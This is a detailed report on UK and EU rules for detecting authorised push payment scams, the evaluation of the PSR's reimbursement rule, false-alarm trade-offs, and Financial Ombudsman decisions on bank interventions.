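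The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the bank should also tell her which factors contributed to the decision and whether another organisation's data influenced it. If the bank held her payment partly because of Scam Signal, that would mean telling her about the signal, and possibly telling a fraudster who was listening. The ICO says organisations "must" explain the decision but "should" give these details, so the bank may have some choice about how much to disclose.

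Privacy law requires banks to respond to a customer's request without undue delay, but it allows them up to a month, or three months in complex cases. A customer buying a house could lose it in that time. The payment rules protect her better, because they require the bank to explain a hold by the end of the next business day and to send or refuse the payment within four business days.

Much of this interpretation could still change. The ICO published its guidance on automated decisions as a draft in March 2026. Regulations that came into force on 12 May require it to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the code as forthcoming.

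### Fear and stress under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. This definition covers software that infers fear from the sound of a customer's voice, even if it makes no attempt to identify her, but not software that infers fear from a transcript. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists the analysis of written text among the European Commission's examples of what falls outside the ban on emotion recognition.

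Stress is a less obvious case. The Commission's guidelines also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, so a supplier might describe its product as measuring strain in the voice. But if the bank used the score to conclude that the customer was afraid, the product would probably still count as emotion recognition.

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that a call centre may still use it on customers, provided it doesn't also track employees' emotions. A staff call assistant picks up both voices, so its developers would have to separate them and analyse emotion only in the customer's.

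The Act lists permitted emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The supplier has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and test its accuracy. The bank has to monitor the system's performance, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. The Act separately requires the bank to tell customers that it uses emotion recognition. Systems that the law permits for detecting or preventing crime are exempt from this requirement, but it is unclear whether a private bank's fraud checks would qualify. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems.

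The UK has no equivalent law. A British bank that scored customers' voices for stress would mainly have to satisfy general data protection rules, including those on fairness and accuracy. That may be difficult because earlier voice-stress products performed poorly. Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for emotional analysis* reports that in 2022 the ICO said it had yet to see any emotion AI that met data protection requirements. The technology has changed since then, but a supplier would still need evidence that its product works.

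### What privacy costs in accuracy

A bank or app developer can reduce the legal and privacy risks by giving the model less information. Wang and colleagues measured the cost with a system called MASK, which alters the transcript of a call before sending it to a large model on a remote server. They tested four such models on real Chinese calls:

| What the model receives | Accuracy | Recall | Personal details removed |
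|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 96% to 98% | 94% to 96% | None |
| Transcript with names, numbers and similar details masked | 94% to 98% | 92% to 100% | All that the software detected |
| Summary written by a small model that could run on a phone | 86% to 89% | 72% to 78% | 90% |
| Counts of selected keywords | 49% to 83% | 32% to 98% | All |
| Counts of each type of personal detail | 27% to 53% | 6% to 16% | All |

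Masking details such as the customer's name and account number barely affected scam detection, because they aren't needed to recognise that a supposed police officer is asking her to move her savings. Summaries made detection much worse, with about a quarter of the scams missed. The keyword counts were unreliable. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 98% of scams with them, but only by flagging practically every innocent call as well.

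The test was probably small. The scores are consistent with a set of about 50 scam calls and 50 innocent ones, in which a single missed scam lowers recall by two percentage points. A test that small can't show whether masking lowers the scores by a few points or not at all.

Masking is also less safe than the removal figures suggest. The researchers checked for remaining personal details with the same kind of software that had removed them, so the check could miss the same details. A customer may also be recognisable without her name, for example if she mentions her late husband's bakery.

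Even with masking, a phone company would still need lawful authority to intercept a call, because it would have to obtain the conversation before it could mask anything. Masking is more useful to a bank that is already allowed to analyse the call but wants to reveal less to an outside AI supplier.

Analysing the call entirely on the handset protects the conversation best, but the small models in the study were much less accurate than the large ones. Extra training may narrow that gap, as it did for *SCRIPTMIND*'s small model.

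Using call data without content avoids exposing the conversation. How much accuracy this loses is unknown, because nobody has published Scam Signal's recall for transfers or compared it with the recall of software that analyses the words of the same calls.

MASK's results come from calls with fraudsters, and masking may hinder detection more when a bank questions a coached customer. If she says she is paying a kitchen company, the bank most needs to check the company's name. The bank could keep the original transcript on its own system, compare the name with the receiving account there, and send only the masked version to the supplier.

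## What the UK evaluation shows about fraud losses

The best UK evidence on whether customers are losing less money comes from Frontier Economics, a consultancy the PSR commissioned to evaluate the reimbursement requirement. In July 2026 it concluded that losses to APP scams over Faster Payments had fallen about 21%. Less than three weeks earlier, UK Finance had reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025.

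### Counting scams by the day they happened

The PSR used its legal powers to require data from 23 firms, which together handle 95% of Faster Payments. The firms supplied monthly figures for April 2023 to September 2025. Frontier Economics also interviewed 25 organisations, including 11 banks, and received 15 replies to a voluntary survey.

The evaluators compared April–December 2023 with the year after the rule took effect in October 2024. They treated the nine months in between as a transition because banks could start preparing once the PSR published its final policy in December 2023.

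The evaluators counted each scam in the month the customer paid, not the month she reported it. This would make losses in recent months look too low, because some victims hadn't yet reported them. So for every month, the evaluators counted only the losses that customers reported within six months. In the 2023 period, this captured 80% of the money that customers eventually reported losing.

A simple average would also mislead, because losses peak every summer, and June to September makes up four of the nine months in the first period but only four of the twelve in the last. The evaluators used a regression, a statistical method, to allow for this peak and estimated that losses fell by £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. Without the summer adjustment, the estimate would have been £7.7 million a month.

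Other measures fell too:

| Measure | April to December 2023 | From October 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 | down 36% |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 | down 12% |
| Scam payments per million payments | 122 | 90 | down 26% |
| Average scam payment | £779 | £749 | down 4% |

The evaluators estimate that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year. They divided the fall in scam payments by 1.7, the average number of payments per scam. But that average reached 2 in July 2025, and some banks said fraudsters were having victims make several small payments to avoid triggering alarms. If each scam now involves more payments, the number of scams has fallen by more than the estimate.

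The number of scam payments rose again from April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above the 2023 peak. The total value still fell because most of the increase came from low-value purchase scams.

The most relevant result for coached payments is that the value of impersonation scams, which made up 28% of losses in April 2023, clearly fell. The value of romance and invoice scams also clearly fell. However, the evaluators couldn't apply the six-month limit to their figures for each type of scam, so these falls may be smaller once late reports are counted, especially for romance scams.

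It is also not certain which months the headline estimate covers. Both written reports say the final period runs to September 2025 and the loss charts use data from 19 firms. The webinar slides, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), give June 2025 and 20 firms.

The period the estimate covers matters because the evaluators collected the data between December 2025 and February 2026. A customer who paid a fraudster in late September 2025 had until late March 2026 to report it within six months. If the estimate includes July to September, it probably misses some scams from those months and so exaggerates the fall. If it stops in June, it avoids this problem.

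### Why UK Finance reported higher losses

UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case. Suppose a customer paid £50,000 into a fake investment in March 2024, realised it was a scam in September 2025 and had her claim settled that October. UK Finance would count the £50,000 in 2025. The evaluators would count it in March 2024 but leave it out of their main comparison, because she took more than six months to report it.

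The delay before investment scams surface could explain much of the increase in UK Finance's figures. These scams may take 18 months on average to surface, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 probably began before the rule. According to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, investment losses rose by 40% in 2025, to £221.5 million. That increase of about £63 million is roughly two thirds of the £92 million increase in all APP losses.

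But old cases can't explain everything. UK Finance reported that losses to purchase scams rose by 20%, to £118.1 million, and somebody who pays for a phone that never arrives usually finds out within weeks. Frontier Economics found that the value of purchase scams stayed close to its April 2023 level. Both findings can be true if losses dipped in 2024 and then recovered, because UK Finance measures the increase from 2024 and Frontier's comparison starts in 2023.

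The evaluators also regrouped their own data by the date of the claim. On that basis, losses were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams, rose by 21% over the same period.

The close match suggests the two sets of data are consistent, but it doesn't show that the extra claims came from old scams. The evaluators had no claims data for October to December 2025, so they assumed claims continued at the July to September rate. Scam payments had also started rising again before the second half of 2025, while the 21% fall is an average over the whole year. Delayed reports, the rise in scam payments and the assumed months may all contribute to the difference, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

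UK Finance's total for the first half of 2026 was 22% higher than a year earlier. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers only payments that start through open banking, reports that the value of fraud fell slightly in the first quarter of 2026 but was still above the previous year's level. The average loss fell to £676, which fits the shift towards smaller scams. Late reporting may explain part of the rise, because some of the cases that banks closed in early 2026 will have begun before October 2024. It will be a much weaker explanation if the totals are still rising in 2027.

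### Whether the rule caused the fall

The fall is statistically significant, so ordinary monthly variation is unlikely to explain it. That doesn't show that the rule caused the fall, because the rule applied to nearly every bank on the same day, leaving no comparable group of banks without it.

Former members of the voluntary code come closest to a comparison group, because they were already refunding most of their customers' losses. But they also faced a new cost when they were the receiving bank.

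The evaluators instead looked at which firms improved most. Before the rule, the firms with the highest fraud rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. These firms had the most to lose from paying refunds. Their fraud rates then changed as follows:

| Fraud rate by value | Five firms with the highest earlier rates | Five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
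|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
| Scam money customers sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

This is the strongest evidence that the rule worked, but some of the pattern would probably have appeared without it. A firm may have a very high fraud rate one year because a gang has found a gap in its checks, and the rate falls sharply once the firm closes the gap. Firms that start with poor controls also have more improvements that are easy to make.

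Banks' accounts to the evaluators support a role for the rule. One firm outside the voluntary code expected its losses to rise from a relatively small amount to between £15 million and £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm called this financial risk "the main driver behind the investment". Six of the 12 firms outside the code introduced or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had been members or had refunded customers at similar rates.

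The overall difference in activity was small, though. Firms outside the code reported about eight significant increases in activity each, and firms inside it about seven. The evaluators got these counts by classifying the firms' written answers and describe the results as illustrative.

Several other changes took effect around the same time. The PSR extended Confirmation of Payee to more firms in October 2024, and the longer payment holds and the industry-wide Scam Signal service followed within weeks. The evaluators argue that the largest banks had used Confirmation of Payee since 2020, covering about 90% of payments, so most of its effect probably came earlier. They don't estimate the effect of the longer holds separately.

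Losses may also have started to fall before the rule took effect. When the evaluators counted January to March 2024 as part of the earlier period, the estimated fall shrank from £6.1 million to £5.5 million a month, which suggests that losses were already lower in those months than in 2023. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, as the evaluators assume, or something else may have been reducing fraud.

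The evaluators' main reply is that fraud would have grown without the rule, because people make more payments online and fraudsters have better AI tools. If so, comparing losses with 2023 understates what the rule achieved. BioCatch data in UK Finance's report offers some support for this, showing that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. BioCatch sells fraud detection, and it may have counted more attempts partly because it got better at spotting them. But if attempts grew by anything close to 62%, a fall in losses would be more impressive.

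The rule probably caused part of the £73 million fall, but the evidence doesn't show whether it caused most of the fall or a modest share.

### Fraud outside the rule

Tighter controls on the payments that the rule covers may have pushed fraudsters towards other payments, an effect called displacement. Consumers' APP fraud losses on payments to foreign accounts, which the rule excludes, were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The number of cases nearly quadrupled, to 11,900. Scams between accounts at the same bank, which the rule also excludes, grew from fewer than 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, although the money lost did not rise as much.

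Scam losses through crypto exchanges are harder to interpret. Frontier Economics estimates that they rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, based on data from 13 firms. But they were rising before the PSR finalised the rule and have fallen slightly since it took effect. Many banks also included crypto payments in the data behind the 21% fall, so adding the whole increase to the cost of the rule would count some losses twice.

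There is little sign of a general move to unauthorised fraud. Losses from unauthorised fraud were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025, although card fraud rose and fraud through online and telephone banking fell.

Most people interviewed for the evaluation thought fraudsters were at least partly switching to other types of payment. The data can't show how much of the increase in international scams would have happened anyway.

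### What the rule cost

The PSR's policies increased banks' annual spending, excluding refunds, by an estimated £44 million to £56 million. Detecting and preventing fraud accounted for £31 million to £42 million of this, and most of the rest went on handling claims.

These estimates are rough. The evaluators scaled up figures from 17 firms to the whole market. When a firm couldn't say how much of a cost was due to the policies, the evaluators assumed 50% for the lower estimate and 80% for the higher one.

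The net benefit excludes refunds because they move a loss from the customer to the banks without reducing it. Banks refunded a larger share of losses, which cost them £39 million a year, but the fall in fraud saved them the same amount. Customers gained that £39 million in extra refunds, plus £34 million from avoiding losses that banks would not previously have refunded. Customers' gains therefore total £73 million, which should not be added to the £73 million fall in fraud.

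The evaluators' calculation looks like this:

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in APP scam losses | £73 million |
| Added costs to banks | £44 million to £56 million |
| **Net benefit** | **£17 million to £29 million** |
| Extra benefit if late-reported scams fell at the same rate | £18 million |
| Extra cost if the rule caused the whole rise in international scams | £39 million |
| **Net benefit on both assumptions** | **-£4 million to £8 million** |

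The result therefore depends heavily on displacement. If the £18 million is right and banks' costs were at the top of the range, the net benefit disappears once the rule caused about 90% of the rise in international scams. With the lower costs, a net benefit remains even if the rule caused the entire rise.

The £18 million is uncertain. The evaluators argue that late-reported scams tend to be large, so banks have at least as much reason to prevent them as scams reported sooner. But late-reported scams are often investment scams, which banks find hard to spot. If late-reported losses had instead risen by 21%, the £18 million would be a cost.

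The evaluators believe the net benefit is still positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule and because they put no money value on the distress that customers avoided. They estimate that about 29,600 fewer people a year suffer long-term effects, based on a survey in which 85% of victims reported such effects. They also put no money value on fraud that the rule may have moved into crypto or on the harm that payment checks do to genuine customers, both of which would reduce the net benefit.

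### The criticism that refunds don't stop fraud

UK Finance writes in the foreword to its annual report that "Reimbursement is important, but it is not stopping the fraud". It points out that criminal gangs keep the stolen money even when the victim gets a refund.

The rule was also meant to make banks prevent more scams, and the evaluation suggests that it did. According to the same foreword, losses to impersonation, invoice and chief executive scams fell to record lows, partly because the industry invested in prevention. Some of that investment came from banks that wanted to avoid paying refunds.

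The criticism is more convincing for scams that banks struggle to detect. One bank described prevention of small, one-off purchase scams as "almost non-existent", because alerts on every such payment would overwhelm its staff. For these scams, the rule may mainly redistribute losses, at least until online marketplaces do more to check sellers.

The evaluators found no evidence for some banks' argument that refunds make customers careless. The share of claims from repeat claimants was already rising before the rule and didn't rise any faster afterwards. This test is limited because the data don't show when someone has claimed from two different banks.

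### What the evaluation can say about AI

Twelve of the 23 firms said they had used outside companies' tools against APP scams since 2023. These tools included data as well as software that profiles customers' behaviour, and many banks build their own models, so the figure doesn't show how many banks use AI. Twenty firms had expanded their in-house monitoring, and one bank said it ran 33 AI models to detect fraud.

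The evaluation doesn't estimate the effect of any single tool. Banks made many changes at once, so even a clear fall in one bank's losses wouldn't show which change had caused it. Frontier Economics did collect some banks' own results:

| What the bank changed | Result it reported | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New detection software and £3.6 million for fraud staff | Share of scam value detected before payment rose by 43% from 2021, to 53% in 2025 | The extra staff may account for much of it |
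| Call status on the app's home screen and new detection rules | Over 70% fewer bank impersonation scams since 2024 | Impersonation losses were falling across the industry |
| Upgrade to an outside company's scoring model | Detected fraud rose by 55% in one month | Fraudsters may have attempted more that month |
| Greater capacity to send alerts to investigators | Alerts rose by 207% and the value of fraud prevented by 193% | Scam attempts were probably rising too |

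The last result is useful because it includes the number of alerts. The value of fraud prevented per alert fell by only about 5%, so the additional alerts prevented nearly as much fraud, on average, as the original ones. This suggests the bank had been checking too few payments.

Banks told the evaluators that experienced staff could need several calls, sometimes lasting hours, to persuade one customer that she was being scammed, and that she might still refuse to believe it. Software that helped staff persuade customers sooner could be more useful than software that only produced extra alerts for them to handle.

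### A trial that could measure one tool

A bank could measure the effect of a staff call assistant like Westpac's by introducing it at random:

1. The bank chooses at random which members of its fraud team will use the assistant. Both groups receive the same training in questioning customers, so that the software doesn't get credit for a refresher course.
2. When the fraud system flags a payment for a call, a computer assigns the customer at random to one of the two groups. Any later flagged payments she makes go to the same group.
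3. The assistant also analyses the other group's calls but shows those employees nothing. This reveals which scams it would have noticed.
4. The bank follows each customer for at least six months and records whether she lost money to that scam.
5. It compares the share of real scams that succeeded in each group.

No customer would get less protection than now, because the comparison group would still speak to trained staff. Choosing the employees at random would also make the comparison fairer than Westpac's.

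If the trial counted only the payment the bank flagged, it would record a case like Miss M's as a success, even though her money left by another route. The bank should therefore ask customers whether they paid the fraudster some other way, including from an account held elsewhere.

The scams that staff prevented are also difficult to identify. A customer who loses money can make a claim, but if the bank stops the payment, the customer may never find out that it was a scam. Reviewers who don't know which group handled the call could decide whether each payment was a scam, using evidence such as other victims' reports about the receiving account.

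### How many payments the trial needs

Suppose half of the real scams that reach staff currently succeed, and the bank wants to know whether the assistant cuts this to 40%. The 50% is an assumption, but it doesn't seem absurd, given that one bank in the table detected 53% of scam value.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and no more than a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect. The number of real scams needed in each group is then approximately:

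n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 - 0.4)² = 384

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388. If 4% of flagged payments are scams, each group needs 388 / 0.04 = 9,700 flagged payments, or 19,400 in total.

The total changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What the trial has to detect | Scams per group | Flagged payments in total |
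|---|---|---|
| Fall from 50% to 40%, with 4% of flags being scams | 388 | 19,400 |
| The same fall, with 25% of flags being scams | 388 | about 3,100 |
| Fall from 50% to 45%, with 4% of flags being scams | about 1,565 | about 78,000 |
| Fall from 50% to 40% among coached customers, if they are a fifth of the scams in the first row | 388 | 97,000 |

These figures assume that reviewers can identify nearly every scam, including those that staff stopped. If they can't, the bank could compare the share of all flagged payments in each group that were completed scams. In the first example, that share would fall from 2% to 1.6%. The comparison is fair because random assignment should give both groups about the same proportion of scams at the start, but the trial would need about 34,700 flagged payments instead of 19,400.

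Differences between employees would further increase the number of scams needed. Some employees are better at persuading customers than others, so 20 scams handled by one person provide less information than 20 handled by different people. If each employee handled 20 scams and results for the same employee had a correlation of 0.02, the number needed would rise by 38%, from 388 to about 535 scams per group.

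A large bank could probably find enough cases. A bank with a tenth of the APP cases in UK Finance's 2025 figures would have handled about 25,000 successful scams that year, although many were small purchases that staff never saw. Collecting the calls might take a few months, but waiting for victims to come forward would take longer, particularly if the bank included investment scams.

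## False alarms, missed scams and harm to customers

In the trial just described, about 96 of every 100 flagged payments would be genuine. The customers making them have to wait, answer questions or visit a branch, while scams the bank failed to flag go through. The Financial Ombudsman Service's decisions give the most detailed accounts of how both mistakes harm people.

### Why false alarms outnumber scams

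Take an invented example. A bank's customers make 1,000,000 payments, of which 500 are scams. The bank's detector has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments:

- It catches 500 × 0.8 = 400 scams and misses 100.
- It stops 999,500 × 0.01 = 9,995 genuine payments.

That is about 25 false alarms for every scam caught, even though the detector is right about 99% of genuine payments. FICO's consultant gave a ratio of three to one for Scam Signal. To match that while still catching 400 scams, this detector could wrongly flag only 1,200 payments, or about 0.12% of all genuine payments (one in 830).

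Real scams are rarer than in this example. Frontier Economics counted about 90 per million payments after the refund rule began. At that rate, the same detector would catch 72 scams in a million payments and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, or about 139 for each scam caught. To reduce that to three, it could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of genuine payments. Banks make the task easier by focusing on large payments and new payees, where scams are more common.

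A second signal can also help. Suppose the bank in the first example stops a flagged payment only if the customer is also on a long incoming call. Such calls accompany 70% of the scams the detector caught and 5% of all genuine payments. The result depends on how often they accompany the genuine payments that the detector wrongly flagged:

| Share of wrongly flagged payments with a long call | False alarms | Scams caught | False alarms per scam |
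|---|---|---|---|
| Call signal not used | 9,995 | 400 | 25 |
| 5%, the same as for other genuine payments | about 500 | 280 | 1.8 |
| 30% | about 3,000 | 280 | 11 |
| 100% | 9,995 | 280 | 36 |

With 5%, the two signals make their mistakes independently, and nearly all the false alarms disappear. With 100%, using the second signal causes the bank to miss another 120 scams without avoiding any false alarms. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, since people do call each other about large payments. For example, a home buyer may well be on the phone to her solicitor while she sends the deposit.

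Requiring both signals lets through 220 scams instead of 100. The bank could instead stop any payment that either signal flagged. If the signals were independent, it would catch 470 scams but also stop more than 59,000 genuine payments.

### How many held payments are genuine

Banks gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on how many payments they hold, how many of those are genuine or how long customers wait. One bank said in a survey, without giving figures, that it held more payments after the refund rule began but now resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones.

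A bank's own count of false alarms could also be wrong. In December 2024 HSBC paused a payment by Miss Z, questioned her in two calls and then released it. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6128391*, a fraudster was coaching her by phone while she spoke to the bank. Her payment would have looked like a false alarm until she reported the scam.

The rest of the evidence on inconvenience comes mainly from interviews. One bank told Frontier Economics that it was asking far more questions and freezing more payments than ever, and admitted "that's an annoyance, that's a nuisance". Another worried about businesses, because a held payment can stop a firm from paying its staff.

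The open banking industry has also complained. One company showed the evaluators payments that took customers through six to 16 screens. It also reported that the share of customers completing their payments fell by about 10 percentage points after one bank began asking them to use a card reader for first payments to a merchant. The company has an interest in fewer checks, but a drop after one specific change is better evidence than a general complaint.

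Some customers who complained about a check later decided that the bank had been looking after them. The Ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year. In its summary report for the evaluation, Frontier Economics found limited evidence of material wider harm. But complaint numbers and payment volumes would miss a good deal of harm, because a customer who loses an afternoon to a blocked payment is unlikely to go to the Ombudsman and will probably keep using Faster Payments to pay bills.

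### What a false alarm does to a customer

On the morning of 20 November 2024, Miss D tried to move about £14,000 from NatWest to her own account at another firm. NatWest's system stopped the transfer because it resembled high-value scams that the bank was seeing at the time. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5849948* describes what happened next:

1. Miss D received a call about the payment, but it put her straight into a queue. She hung up after several minutes.
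2. She rang back and reached the fraud team on a bad line, shortly before an online meeting. NatWest agreed to call her around midday.
3. It didn't call. After waiting an hour she rang again, and an employee transferred her to an automated line that asked her to key in her 16-digit card number. Miss D is visually impaired and would have struggled to do this, so she ended the call.
4. She rang once more and explained the problem. Staff passed her to a person, and NatWest released the payment after asking her more questions.

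The payment went through the same day. Miss D found the questions intrusive and the employee demeaning, but the ombudsman listened to the recording and thought that the questions were reasonable and that NatWest had been right to block the payment until it had spoken to her. She received £250 for the missed call, the poor phone lines and the automated system. NatWest should have known to keep her away from that system, because she had mentioned her impairment on an earlier call.

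Other decisions also treat the block separately from how the bank handles it. In New Zealand, the exchange rate moved against a customer while his bank checked a $500,000 payment he wanted to make for gold. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports that he received no compensation for the delay but accepted $1,500 for the bank's poor explanation of it. In Britain, Lawley (2025), in *DRN-5637429*, faulted Santander for failing to follow up a block on a customer's account, but considered the £175 it had already paid her sufficient.

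Mr K spent six hours trying to make a payment from his Halifax account. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5568686* found that the bank's only error was to block his online banking and not check this before he left the branch, so his compensation did not cover the six hours.

A bank can also restrict an account more than it needs to. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5811182*, RBS stopped Mr M from using money that had already cleared and was not being checked, and from seeing his account online. The ombudsman could see no reason for either restriction.

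The longest disruption among these cases lasted about six weeks. Santander blocked Ms W's online and mobile banking because she was reluctant to answer all of its questions about a payment. Her debit card still worked, but she was abroad, where it was of limited use. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5746005*, Santander eventually let her make the payment after warning her about investment fraud. This doesn't establish that the investment was genuine, so the case may not have been a false alarm.

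Banks have little financial reason to reduce false alarms, because they pay compensation of only a few hundred pounds, and only to people who complain and for poor service. By contrast, a missed £10,000 scam that the refund rule covers costs the sending bank about £5,000.

### When a missed scam leads to a refund

A bank can miss a scam without being at fault. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5785722*, Ms I lost money to a fake job that required her to pay for tasks. Her payments went to a crypto firm, sometimes several in a day, but they looked much like her normal spending. The ombudsman found that NatWest had no reason to question them, so she got nothing back.

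Under the reimbursement requirement, a bank owes a refund for an eligible scam even if it could not have prevented it. For payments outside the rule, such as transfers to a customer's own crypto account, the customer generally has to show that the bank's failure caused the loss. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5786698* explains the test most fully. The ombudsman asks:

1. Should the bank have intervened, given what it knew about the payment and the customer?
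2. What would a proportionate intervention have involved at the time?
3. Would that intervention, more likely than not, have prevented the loss?

Ms I's claim failed on the first question, while a couple's claim in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5694836* failed on the third. The husband had joined a group chat about crypto investments, and in February 2025 he sent more than £60,000 from NatWest, nearly all of it through his own account with another firm. The ombudsman thought NatWest should have intervened. But the other firm had questioned him twice, and he had told it that nobody was helping him and implied that he was keeping the crypto. The ombudsman saw no reason to think he would have told NatWest anything different.

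The couple therefore lost their claim against NatWest because of what he had said to another company. The recorded calls were probably the best available evidence of how he would have answered further questions from NatWest. The outcome may still seem unfair, especially as NatWest had asked him too little.

Messages to the fraudster can serve the same purpose. In September 2024 Santander stopped a £19,999 payment by Mr and Mrs B, who were moving money to an investment scam through accounts in their own names. Mrs B said she was opening a savings account. The employee then described almost exactly the scam they were in, and added that fraudsters tell customers to lie. She denied it all, then wrote to the fraudster that the employee had "pretty much summarised our situation". A second call a week later was no more successful. The ombudsman concluded that further warnings would have made no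 difference (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6332340*).

### Would a branch visit have worked?

Mr and Mrs B argued that Santander should have sent them to a branch with evidence of where the money was going, and that staff there would have called the police. Miss Z made a similar argument against HSBC. Callers posing as officials from her home country had accused her of money laundering and threatened her with repatriation. She had told the bank that she was paying a relative abroad for tuition fees. She said HSBC had relied on her answers although it should have known that customers' answers are unreliable in such scams.

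The ombudsman rejected both arguments. He thought the fraudsters would have prepared the customers for the visit, and Miss Z's fraudsters already had forged documents that would have been hard to check from the UK. He also thought a branch visit would have been disproportionate to the risk HSBC could see in Miss Z's case, because her answers were confident and plausible. HSBC had already refunded 75% of her loss, but he would not have required any refund.

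The Ombudsman's investigators had disagreed, recommending a full refund for Miss Z and a partial one for Mr and Mrs B. Evidently, people in the same organisation can disagree about what another hour of questioning would have achieved in the same scam.

Two customers did go to a branch, and the scams continued. Ms L, the Co-operative Bank customer mentioned earlier, denied in all four of her calls that anyone had coached her. The bank asked her to bring identification and the paperwork for a loan she said was for her garden. The loan was real, so the paperwork raised no concerns, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. However, the paperwork did not show where the money was going, which the bank needed to know.

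In January 2024 Halifax stopped a £20 payment from Mr S, doubted his story about a house extension and called him into a branch. He spent more than an hour there with the police, but they didn't uncover the scam either. Another firm had closed his account the day before, and a second did so a few days later, telling him he was probably being scammed. He kept paying and sent about £174,000 in all, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5922437*.

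Halifax was right to be suspicious of Mr S, but the visit still hurt him. He said that the police took his passport and driving licence and questioned him in front of other customers, and that he felt humiliated and stopped trusting the bank. The ombudsman doubted that this made him more likely to keep paying, but agreed that the matter should have been handled more sensitively. Halifax paid him £225 for this, on top of £60 for delays.

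These cases support the ombudsman's doubts about branch visits, but they are a biased sample. When a visit stops a scam, the customer has no loss to complain about. The ombudsman therefore sees mostly the visits that failed, and its decisions can't show how often branch visits work.

Customers tend to do better in complaints to an ombudsman when nothing suggests that they would have lied to their bank. In CIFO's *CS25 Case Study Investment Scams*, a bank in the Channel Islands gave a couple an online warning before a payment much larger than usual for them. The ombudsman decided that the bank should have phoned them, and that a conversation would probably have stopped the scam. By contrast, Bank of Scotland should have questioned Mrs D in a branch, but the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5861491* provisionally found that this would not have helped, because she had misled other firms on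 the scammer's advice.

A bank can miss a scam even when the customer answers its questions truthfully. In 2018, Ms G told HSBC that she was paying to lease equipment, which was true, but the bank never asked what the equipment was for. It was for mining cryptocurrency. HSBC accused her of misleading it, but the ombudsman said the bank was responsible for asking the right questions. He still provisionally rejected her claim. She had a brochure, a professional-looking lease and a recommendation from a property firm she trusted, so he thought better questions would only have reassured the bank.

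The decisions described here include more refusals than is typical. Cavaglieri reports in *Revolut still the worst UK firm for fraud complaints, warns Which?* that the Ombudsman found for the customer in 32% of all fraud and scam complaints between January and August 2025. Among the ten firms with the most APP complaints, the share ranged from 23% at Wise to 41% at Monzo. Most of those decisions probably concerned scams that happened before the refund rule took effect.

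Better detection could change how ombudsmen decide these cases. They judge a bank by good industry practice at the time, so a customer like Miss Z might have a stronger case once most banks use call signals. She could argue that her bank had evidence that did not depend on what she said while frightened, though that argument does not come up in any of these decisions.

### When a false answer becomes a reason to refuse

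When the reimbursement requirement covers a payment, the bank has to show that the customer was grossly negligent, and it may cite what she said when she paid. The Payment Systems Regulator has clarified that the accuracy of her answers counts when judging whether the bank's warning was specific enough, but that a false answer doesn't automatically make her grossly negligent. This gives banks a stronger argument than the original guidance did, because a lie may explain why the warning was wrong.

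The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937* applies the clarification to a small company that lost £23,500 in November 2024. A caller claiming to be from Zempler Bank told a director that the company's account was at risk. The director asked him to ring back from a number associated with the bank, and the caller did so by spoofing one. He then guided the director through the app, describing each screen before it appeared.

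The director gave a false payment reason and continued past a message that the payee's name didn't match. Zempler refused a refund because he had ignored its warnings. The ombudsman overturned the refusal. Zempler showed most of the warnings to everyone, none of them mentioned spoofed numbers, and the fraudster was there to explain each one away. When the caller pressed for more payments, the director became suspicious and asked his wife, which the ombudsman took as further evidence that he had not been careless.

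The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5749988* describes a contrasting case. In April 2025 Miss S, a student, sent £300 to an investment that a friend seemed to be promoting on social media. She then rang NatWest to report a scam. An employee explained that someone had hacked the friend's account and told her never to pay money in order to receive money. Miss S accepted this, but over the next week she made four more payments totalling £1,200, sometimes telling the bank that they were for family or friends.

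The customer said the fraudsters had threatened that she would lose everything if she stopped. The ombudsman accepted that they had bullied her, but thought the scam was simple and the risk obvious after such a clear explanation. He also found that her youth and limited money did not make her vulnerable under the rule. NatWest could therefore refuse the refund.

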